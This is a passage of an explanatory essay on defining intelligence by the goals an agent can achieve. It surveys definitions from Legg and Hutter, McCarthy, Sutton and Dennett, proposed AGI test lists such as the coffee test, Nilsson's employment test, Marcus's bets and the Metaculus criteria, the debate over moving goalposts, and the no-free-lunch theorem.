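# Defining an intelligent agent by the goals it can achieve, and how such tests relate to optimization power

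## Defining an intelligent agent by the goals it can achieve

Many authors in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy define an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals. This definition applies equally to a person, a crow or a computer program, and it requires no theory of how they work internally. One way to use the definition is to list goals and call an agent intelligent if it can achieve them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead measures how small a target an agent hits among all possible outcomes, which he calls optimization power.

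### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that observes and acts on its surroundings in a way that an observer can describe as pursuing something. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on. If a commuter wants to catch the 8:15 train, she is the agent, and the streets, the weather, the station clock and the other passengers are part of her environment. A goal is a set of outcomes to bring about, and the agent achieves it if the actual outcome is in the set. The commuter's goal includes every way the morning could go that ends with her aboard the 8:15, whether she boards dry or soaked.

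It probably makes a difference to her. A preference ordering ranks all outcomes from worst to best for a given agent. Hers might put catching the 8:15 in dry clothes above catching it in wet ones, with the 8:45 below both and no train at all at the bottom. Anyone can turn an ordering into a goal by choosing a cutoff and counting every outcome above it as success. The ordering doesn't determine where the cutoff goes, and the full ordering can't be recovered from the goal alone.

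An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. For example, "punctual" is vague, but a clerk could use ticket-gate records to check whether someone "boards the 8:15 on at least nine working days in ten". A goal list is a proposed operational definition of "intelligent" whose criterion is the completion of a set of goals.

### One sentence from seventy definitions

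The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote what is probably the best-known statement of the goal-based view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

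In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain their definition, starting from ten given by psychologists. They argue that references to success or profit imply that the agent has an objective, and that the emphasis on learning and adaptation implies that it does not fully know its environment beforehand. Their definition deliberately omits reasoning, planning and memory because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has. They grant that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence.

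The collection supports Legg and Hutter's definition less strongly than its size would lead one to think, because they chose those ten definitions for taking what they saw as a similar perspective. Others fit less well. The psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" mentions neither goals nor environments, and Legg and Hutter dismiss it because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Their definition is therefore better read as a proposal than as a discovery of what everyone already meant. They come close to agreeing, since they doubt that any definition is objectively correct and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

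The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one "explication". He held that an explication is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong, and judged it by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies these criteria to intelligence. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition is simple and close to ordinary usage, but it does badly on exactness.

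Legg and Hutter's informal working definition of intelligence doesn't specify goals, environments or a pass mark, so it can't settle whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is narrow. Legg and Hutter say it is, because if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. An admirer of Deep Blue could reply that every opponent is a new environment and that the machine wins in a great many of them. The choice of goal is just as open. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might turn out to be the most intelligent life on earth. They go on to replace the definition with a formula that adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A list of goals is a more modest way to supply the missing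 details.

The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter find this less facetious than it sounds, because if intelligence is a general ability that can be seen only in performance on many tasks, naming the tasks may be the most concrete thing anyone can do. Boring's definition is operational, but it gives no way to tell a good test from a bad one. A list of goals has the same weakness unless its author can justify the goals on it.

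### When a system has a goal

*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) similarly defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" seems meant to exclude other things needed to achieve goals, such as muscles, tools and money. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that there was not yet a solid definition independent of human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

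Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), likes McCarthy's definition but sees a difficulty in knowing whether a system has goals. In a July 2016 note, summarized in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he contrasts two ways of thinking about a thermostat. A resident of the house does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. Since the device is the same in both cases, the goal does not seem to be one of its components.

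Sutton's answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) asks how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. Dennett describes three approaches. The physical stance traces electrical currents through the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. The design stance relies on knowledge of the program, but by 1971 the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. The intentional stance assumes that the machine has certain information and the goal of winning, and works out the most rational move. For Dennett, a system is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behavior.

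Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the objection that this definition may be far too broad, since it seems to make anything an agent with a goal, even the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Such a description does help predict what the chess computer will do. A typical position allows very many legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen.

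Dennett argues that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact, so having a goal is not merely a matter of the observer's opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. This argument seems right, though it makes having a goal a matter of degree, since predictions can be better or worse.

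The thermostat is near the bottom of that scale. Dennett notes that the same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter rule that a goal is worth ascribing when it unifies behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat would presumably fail this test, since one switch accounts for everything it does.

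Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, builds Dennett's idea into the definition by calling a system goal-achieving if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Disagreement about particular cases remains. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton denied that large language models have goals. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next piece of text, Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because predicting the text does not influence it. Patel then brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. Sutton appears to require that a goal concern some change in the world outside the system, a condition that his 2020 definition does not obviously contain.

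The question is somewhat easier for a goal list, because whoever writes the list supplies the goals. A commenter in the discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the agent's own, as with an intelligent servant. But the goal still has to be conveyed to the agent. Legg and Hutter consider building the goal in, which restricts each agent to one goal, and explaining it in language, which fails even with a dog. They settle on a reward signal, as in animal training. A poor score may then mean either that the agent could not do the task or only that it never found out what the task was.

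### The parts of a goal list

Suppose we call a machine intelligent if it can win a game of chess, plan a rail journey and repair a bicycle. This definition leaves several decisions open, and any of them can change which machines qualify.

People who write tests tend to choose goals that are hard for people, but difficulty for people can be a poor guide to intelligence. McCarthy gives the example of repeating back a long string of digits. Children's ability to do this correlates with their other intellectual abilities, yet an extremely limited computer can do it easily. Legg and Hutter add that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so a test that relied on sight could underrate them.

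How two machines rank can also depend on the weight given to each goal and the rule for combining results. Suppose machine A always succeeds at chess and journeys but repairs only 10% of bicycles, while machine B succeeds 60% of the time at each of the three. With equal weights, A averages 70% and B 60%. If bicycle repair counts for half and the other goals for a quarter each, A drops to 55% and B stays at 60%. If the rule instead requires at least 50% on every goal, B passes and A fails regardless of the weights. Using a plain average is also a choice of weights, because it counts every goal equally.

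The list also needs a test for completion, which specifies whether the bicycle must only roll or survive a month of use, and whether one success is enough. A game that Legg and Hutter describe shows why the number of attempts matters. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. Always guessing two heads wins a quarter of the time. But when both coins land heads, the player who guessed two wins and the player with the best strategy loses, so a single round is very weak evidence of how good either player is.

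What an agent achieves also depends on its resources, most obviously time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. The totals are about 90 and 36 after 100 steps, but about 900 and 936 after 1,000, so which agent scores higher depends on the time allowed. Money raises the same issue. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* imagines that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve far more goals, but hardly anyone would say that their intelligence has gone up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, also in Legg and Hutter's collection, allows for this by defining intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals.

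The last part is the inference from success to intelligence, which often goes unstated in lists. Legg and Hutter give an example in which it fails. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but on the thirteenth the questioner will shoot a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whether or not they do succeed. Success is also no evidence of intelligence when it is guaranteed, as in an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

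### Criteria, measures and one-sided tests

A list of goals can yield a yes-or-no verdict or a score. McCarthy denied that intelligence is a single thing that a machine either has or lacks, and he proposed to call programs that perform impressively by well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent". Anyone who has a score can turn it into a verdict by choosing a pass mark, but the pass mark will separate agents with nearly equal scores, and the score can't be recovered from the verdict. A pass mark for machines also can't sensibly depend on rank. Legg and Hutter decline to use anything like IQ, which places a person relative to a population, because the population of machines keeps changing as technology improves.

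A yes-or-no criterion is sufficient for intelligence if everything that meets it is intelligent, and necessary if everything intelligent meets it. A definition has to be both. In the test Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine converses by teletype and tries to pass for human. McCarthy calls this test one-sided because a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine could fail if it knew too little about people to imitate one. The chess, journey and bicycle list is not necessary either, since plenty of intelligent people have never learned to play chess. A test can also fail to be sufficient. Turing's observer was supposed to be knowledgeable, and McCarthy reports that in restricted versions of the test some people readily took a rather dumb program for an intelligent one.

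## Lists of goals that have been proposed, and what happened when some were met

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* contains an early list of goals for machines, as well as its famous conversation test. Turing took the list from opponents who granted that a machine could do everything he had mentioned but insisted that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humor, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing noted that they rarely gave reasons. He suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose.

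Some of these items are goals in the sense used here, because an observer could tell whether they had been met. Doing something new is probably the clearest case. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores one forecaster's predictions as of August 13, counts more than a dozen open questions in mathematics that AI agents had answered with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples. Enjoying strawberries is not a goal in this sense, because it depends on what the machine experiences, which nobody knows how to check. Turing thought a machine might conceivably be built to enjoy them, but that trying to build one would be idiotic.

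Later lists mostly contain goals that an observer can check. In 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Like almost every list since, his includes both tasks that need only words and tasks that need a body. As of late 2026, machines are much better at the tasks that need only words.

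### Conversation, coffee, a degree and a job

More recent authors have usually wanted to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses four possible tests in *What is AGI?* (2013). In what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty, they are holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree and doing people's jobs.

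MIRI's conversation test uses the likely conditions of a $100,000 prize that Hugh Loebner had offered since 1990. A program would have to interpret sound and images as well as text, and convince half the judges that it was human during 30 minutes of free conversation. No program won the prize before the contest lapsed. Machines have passed shorter tests that give judges much less evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

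The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, doubted that anyone would ever build a robot able to make coffee in a house it had never seen. A participant in a 2009 workshop turned this remark into a test and described it in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

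He thought that a robot that passed would have most of what AI then lacked, especially the ability to coordinate vision, speech, planning and movement when nobody has set up the problem in advance. He also gave an economic reason why passing would show more than the ability to make coffee. Engineers could program most of the necessary skills by hand, but building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper, so the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that can learn household chores in general. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the article that came out of the workshop, makes the same argument and concludes that cheating would be extremely difficult.

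This argument depends on what developers are willing to spend, so it gets weaker as their budgets grow. A company that hoped to sell millions of household robots might well pay to record coffee-making in thousands of kitchens. But robots do not seem close to passing reliably. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* records July 2026 results for Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model that controls whole humanoid robots. It succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 40% at a task with a ziplock bag. A robot with these success rates would probably have trouble handling coffee filters in an unfamiliar kitchen.

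The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the university test. He would accept that AGI exists when a robot can enroll in a human university, take classes the same way people do and get its degree. Adams and colleagues describe a high-school version in which the student is an avatar on a classroom screen. This is easier for the machine, because hidden staff may do its seeing and hearing for it. But the assessors also look at how it gets on with the other students and whether it affects their learning, which ordinary school exams don't measure. Language models can now do much of the written work for a degree, but they have not attended classes as Goertzel's test requires, and no robot seems to have graduated yet.

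Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test." To pass, AI programs must perform the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

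MIRI favors Nilsson's test over the other three but concedes that no individual does all of those things, although humanity as a whole does. It suggests making the test more precise with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck license. It doubts that any single person could pass the exams for a long list, but argues that a general intelligence with perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself in each job much faster than a person could. Nilsson requires only that a machine be capable of automating a job, because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy whip manufacturing did.

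Another problem is that Nilsson's test refers to "AI programs" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each doing one job, would pass it. According to Adams and colleagues, Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and he argued against building a special-purpose system for each one.

Nobody appears to have gone through Nilsson's sample job by job, but there is some evidence about the first entry, meeting and convention planner. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organize a child's birthday party for some 20 guests by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of being able to organize a wedding for 100. By mid-August it was unclear whether AI could manage the party, and the wedding was clearly still beyond it, which Planned Obsolescence attributed to poor reliability and judgment.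 Progress on programming, however, had overtaken its forecast by early March. Progress across the jobs Nilsson wanted to measure has therefore been uneven, even among those that need little physical skill.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A human would approve some steps and open the bank account. Unlike the other authors, Suleyman says success would show what a machine can do in the world, not whether it is intelligent as such. This restriction is sensible, since a mediocre system could make the money from a lucky product.

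### Five tasks for 2029

A system that meets a single goal can always be suspected of being able to do only that one thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Scientific American that he and two colleagues first looked for one replacement for Turing's test but soon turned to several, reasoning that there is no single test of athletic prowess either.

Marcus later put money on such a list. After Elon Musk said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He took AGI to mean intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better. To make this testable, he adapted work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

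1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and conflicts, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from an ordinary-language specification or by talking with a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries;
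5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus would lose the bet if AI achieved at least three of the goals. He reasoned that one or two successes would not justify calling AI "general". In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to achieve all three. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied a week after the offer.

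In December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet on whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks. They kept the movie, novel, code and proof tasks, but dropped the cooking task because they did not want the bet to depend on robot hardware. They added biographies and obituaries without invented facts, legal briefs without invented cases, quickly mastering almost any new video game, Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. By their count, four of the ten are within reach of ordinary adults, two require experts, and four would test the limits of the most capable people. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would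 not count.

Results on these tasks in 2026 are mixed. The movie and novel tasks are hard to score because "accurately" and "reliably" are not given figures. The programming task is also hard to score, because establishing that 10,000 lines contain no bugs takes a great deal of testing. The cook faces the same obstacles as the coffee robot. The evidence on video games is better. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that the company's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. On the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, however, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. This falls well short of the task's standard, which is to master almost any new game within hours. The same author still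 considered AI agents' writing poor in August, which is a bad sign for the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks.

### The proof task and the formalizations of 2026

Of Marcus's original tasks, the fifth has the wording that can best be compared with an actual event. Mathematicians leave out steps of a proof that a trained reader can supply. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs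 to about 15,000 pages.

This goes well beyond the scale Marcus described, as few mathematical papers approach that length. But each company chose its own theorem, and two successes do not establish that AI could handle an "arbitrary" proof chosen by a skeptic. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a play-money prediction market, had already set a threshold for the task: AI must be able to formalize at least 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to a large online archive in 2029. Traders gave this an 83% chance in May 2026, before either formalization appeared. Marcus and Brundage instead require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. They accept only papers that build on results already in formal libraries, or on results that a limited amount of extra reading would connect to those libraries. The classification of finite simple groups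 covers an enormous amount of mathematics, but nearly all of it is group theory.

People also directed both projects, and Marcus's original sentence leaves open how much direction is acceptable. His bet with Brundage is clearer, with a suggested budget per task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. One researcher's 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem are well within the labor allowance.

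A reader of Marcus asked whether an AI would succeed if it derived a different but valid proof. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take*, an earlier copy of the market, includes a ruling that the translation must be true to the original and that the AI must also translate the statement of the theorem. This requirement is awkward for the classification, because Axiom Math's work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The computer would have rejected a faithful translation of a faulty step, so a complete formal proof had to depart from the text wherever the text was wrong. Taken literally, the goal of turning every published proof into a verified one is impossible, because some published proofs are mistaken.

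AI seems to have done what most readers in 2022 would have taken Marcus to be describing, about three years before his date. He could still insist on the word "arbitrary", and testing AI on a random sample of papers would settle the matter. One success does not lose him the bet. His list runs from what is easiest for most people to what demands the most expertise, but machines have not progressed in that order, since they formalized a 15,000-page proof while still struggling with light bulbs.

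### Two questions on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people estimate when events will happen, and each question has rules for deciding whether the event has occurred. Two of its questions have become common reference points for AGI. The easier one is Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one omits the word "weakly", and Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves most of its criteria as they stood in February 2026. Each question has four requirements, and a single system must meet all of them.

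| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win Loebner's smaller "silver" prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields |
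| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

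Leading models have very likely reached the thresholds for language, knowledge and programming. The remaining items are difficult for different reasons. Fable's 50 hours with *Pokémon FireRed* suggest that *Montezuma's Revenge* is within reach, but the criterion requires that specific game. The limit on SAT exams in training data is almost impossible to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. The long conversation test requires someone to organize it with competent, hostile judges. The model Ferrari has many small parts, and the 36% result on a light bulb suggests that assembling it will be difficult.

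In late October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus estimated that weakly general AI would arrive in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033, with a range of October 2028 to June 2045 for general AI. By February 2026, the estimate for general AI had moved only to April 2033. The robot requirement probably accounts for a good part of the gap between the two dates, though it is hard to tell from the estimates alone.

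Critics of both questions object that neither list requires generality, because a developer could train a system for exactly those tasks. Defenders reply that the rules require one unified system rather than a bundle of programs built for each task, and that a system able to do such different things could presumably do many others. This reply is reasonable, but it is weaker when developers built the system to resolve one of the questions.

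### Definitions that most people would fail

By 2022, one could list about twenty testable definitions of AGI. The most lenient required a system to beat chance on a multiple-choice test for which it had no specific training. Others required it to drive a truck from coast to coast across the United States, write a *New York Times* bestseller, defeat a human lawyer in a case with no obvious winner, or replace more than half of all human jobs. The strictest definition was one that no machine could ever satisfy, which is apparently what some skeptics have in mind.

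The great majority of people would fail almost all of these tests, except those based on Turing's. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes this objection. A commenter there proposes a less demanding standard, that AGI must perform every computer task as well as a median human with the appropriate training. No actual person could meet even this standard, because nobody has time to train for every task.

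The seriousness of the complaint depends on the purpose of the test. A test that most people fail does not work as a definition of general intelligence, because people are the standard example of it. Passing may still show that something is intelligent, as McCarthy said of Turing's test, if everything that passes is intelligent. One definition on the 2022 list counted success at the International Mathematical Olympiad as AGI. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level but all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence reports that several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Very few people could do that, and many intelligent people could not solve any of the problems, so success at the olympiad is not necessary for general intelligence. A perfect score does not establish whether it is sufficient.

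The jobs criterion is easier to meet if it counts workers than if it counts distinct occupations. Many people could learn to work as a cashier or on an assembly line in a few weeks, so a versatile person might manage the jobs that half of all workers hold. Half of the occupations in an official classification would be much harder, since that would include surgeons, pilots and many engineers. An ape or a dog copes flexibly with many situations but fails every test on the list, so anyone who thinks that animals have some degree of general intelligence will find all twenty too strict.

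### Chess and the habit of dropping goals

Chess once seemed an obvious entry for such lists. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that the inventor of a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and researchers stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Adams and colleagues consider Deep Blue a classic example of the narrow approach, and they treat Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, in much the same way.

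Some observers see this as moving the goalposts. They think people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a computer does it better than they can. One psychological explanation is that we attribute intelligence to things that seem to have minds, and withdraw it once we can follow the mechanism. If this happened with chess, then chess was dropped unfairly, because brains have mechanisms too, and a person would not become less intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how her brain worked. But the accusation is sometimes based on doubtful history. For example, it is hard to find anyone from 150 years ago who considered factoring large numbers the pinnacle of intelligence, though people then are sometimes said to have thought so.

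The alternative is that researchers had thought good chess required broad intelligence, and learned from Deep Blue that it did not. The record can help decide between these explanations. If researchers were learning, they should be able to name something that the goal had seemed to guarantee and that the successful machine lacked. Their case is stronger if someone doubted the goal before the machine met it, because a reason invented afterward is easier to suspect.

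In 1958, Newell and colleagues warned that a device as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg might play excellent chess and teach us little about the mind, though they saw no sign of one. Almost four decades later, Deep Blue came fairly close to that description, since it was useless for anything but chess. Watson had a similar limitation. Moving its technology to insurance or call centers took significant reprogramming and required people to score the relevant data. Good had predicted that ultra-intelligence would soon follow grandmaster-level chess programs, but it did not, and it is hard to see how he could have defended the prediction.

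A MIRI writer imagines being an AI scientist in the 1960s and taking a car that could drive itself through real traffic as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google made the problem easier, at great expense, by mapping almost every road, ramp and parking lot in precise detail before its cars drove there. Few people in the 1960s would have considered that option. The coffee test's designers made a similar assumption about cost when they argued that only a robot with general learning skills could pass.

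People have also made the rules of the newer tests easier as well as harder. Marcus tightened his 2022 bet by requiring a single system. Davis, who had framed the proof task in Marcus's bet with Brundage, agreed to a narrower, easier version after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An earlier version of the Metaculus question on general AI required at least 75% on every subject in the knowledge test as well as the 90% average, but by February 2026 only the average remained.

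There may be a more general reason why machines keep meeting goals without having the abilities people expected. The Planned Obsolescence forecasts note that their milestones were chosen partly for being easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Forecasters want tasks with clear results, and so do developers, because a clear result gives them something to train a system on. If this explanation is right, lists of goals will tend to contain the tasks that machines achieve first, and the people who write the lists will often be surprised by how few other abilities come with them. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, makes the related observation that progress in AI teaches us as much about the question of machine intelligence as about the answer.

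This defense was stronger for Deep Blue than it is for current systems. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the language models of 2026 write software, solve olympiad problems and finish video games without special training for each game, so it is harder to say what they lack. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who infer AGI from such results, even from solutions to open mathematical problems, confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. They may be right. But critics can give the same reply after any success on any list, so it carries little weight unless they also say in advance which results would change their minds, as Marcus did in 2022.

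A dispute from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell learning from moving the goalposts. In January, Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would probably not be able to write, from scratch, a publishable paper for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After a run of AI proofs that summer, the author announced that this prediction had been wrong. Several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper. The author came to regard the wording as ambiguous but still considered the prediction wrong in spirit, having mostly had the mathematics in mind. The critics were applying the original criterion, which called for a paper, though probably few people in January expected the writing to be the hard part.

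## Choosing and weighting the goals

Marcus and Brundage left cooking out of their bet, which removed the only task on Marcus's earlier list that needs a body. Anyone who lists goals has to make decisions like this. Including every possible goal with equal weight would avoid these decisions, but then every agent that has to find out its goal by trial would get the same score.

### Why all goals cannot count equally

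The reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Some methods search for a good solution by trying one possibility after another, and an objective function gives each possibility a score. The theorem shows that all such methods do equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions, as long as they never try the same possibility twice.

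An example with three drawers is small enough to check by hand. Each drawer contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Each arrangement is a goal in the sense used here, because it specifies which drawers count as success. Ann and Ben may each open two drawers. Ann always opens the left and middle ones. Ben opens the left drawer first and tries to learn from it, opening the middle drawer if he finds a coin and the right one if he doesn't.

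| Drawers with coins | Coins Ann finds | Coins Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both average one coin per arrangement, as would someone opening two drawers at random. Ben's attempt to learn does not help him, because the contents of the left drawer give no information about the others. Whatever he finds in it, four arrangements remain possible, and each unopened drawer has a coin in two of them. The general theorem holds for the same reason.

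Any ranking of Ann and Ben therefore depends on which arrangements count. Ben wins by eight coins to seven if we leave out the arrangement with a coin only in the middle drawer, and Ann wins by the same margin if we leave out the one with a coin only on the right. Rankings of agents likewise depend on which goals we include. No agent does better than one that acts at random when we average over every possible goal, so to tell agents apart, we must favor some goals over others.

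This applies only to agents that have to discover the goal as they go. It doesn't apply to an agent that can take on any goal it is given, because that agent is like a searcher who knew the arrangement beforehand, who would find 11 coins in total.

Some critics have concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, which gives environments unequal weights. They concede that a more general theorem of this kind might limit what computable agents can achieve, but say they know of none. The theorem also gives little reason for pessimism about the actual world, where the past is usually some guide to the future. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions such theorems while arguing that people are not intelligent across all domains either. Psychologists' general factor of intelligence, *g*, reflects that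 people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, but it does not show how many kinds of task no human can do.

### Goals that people care about

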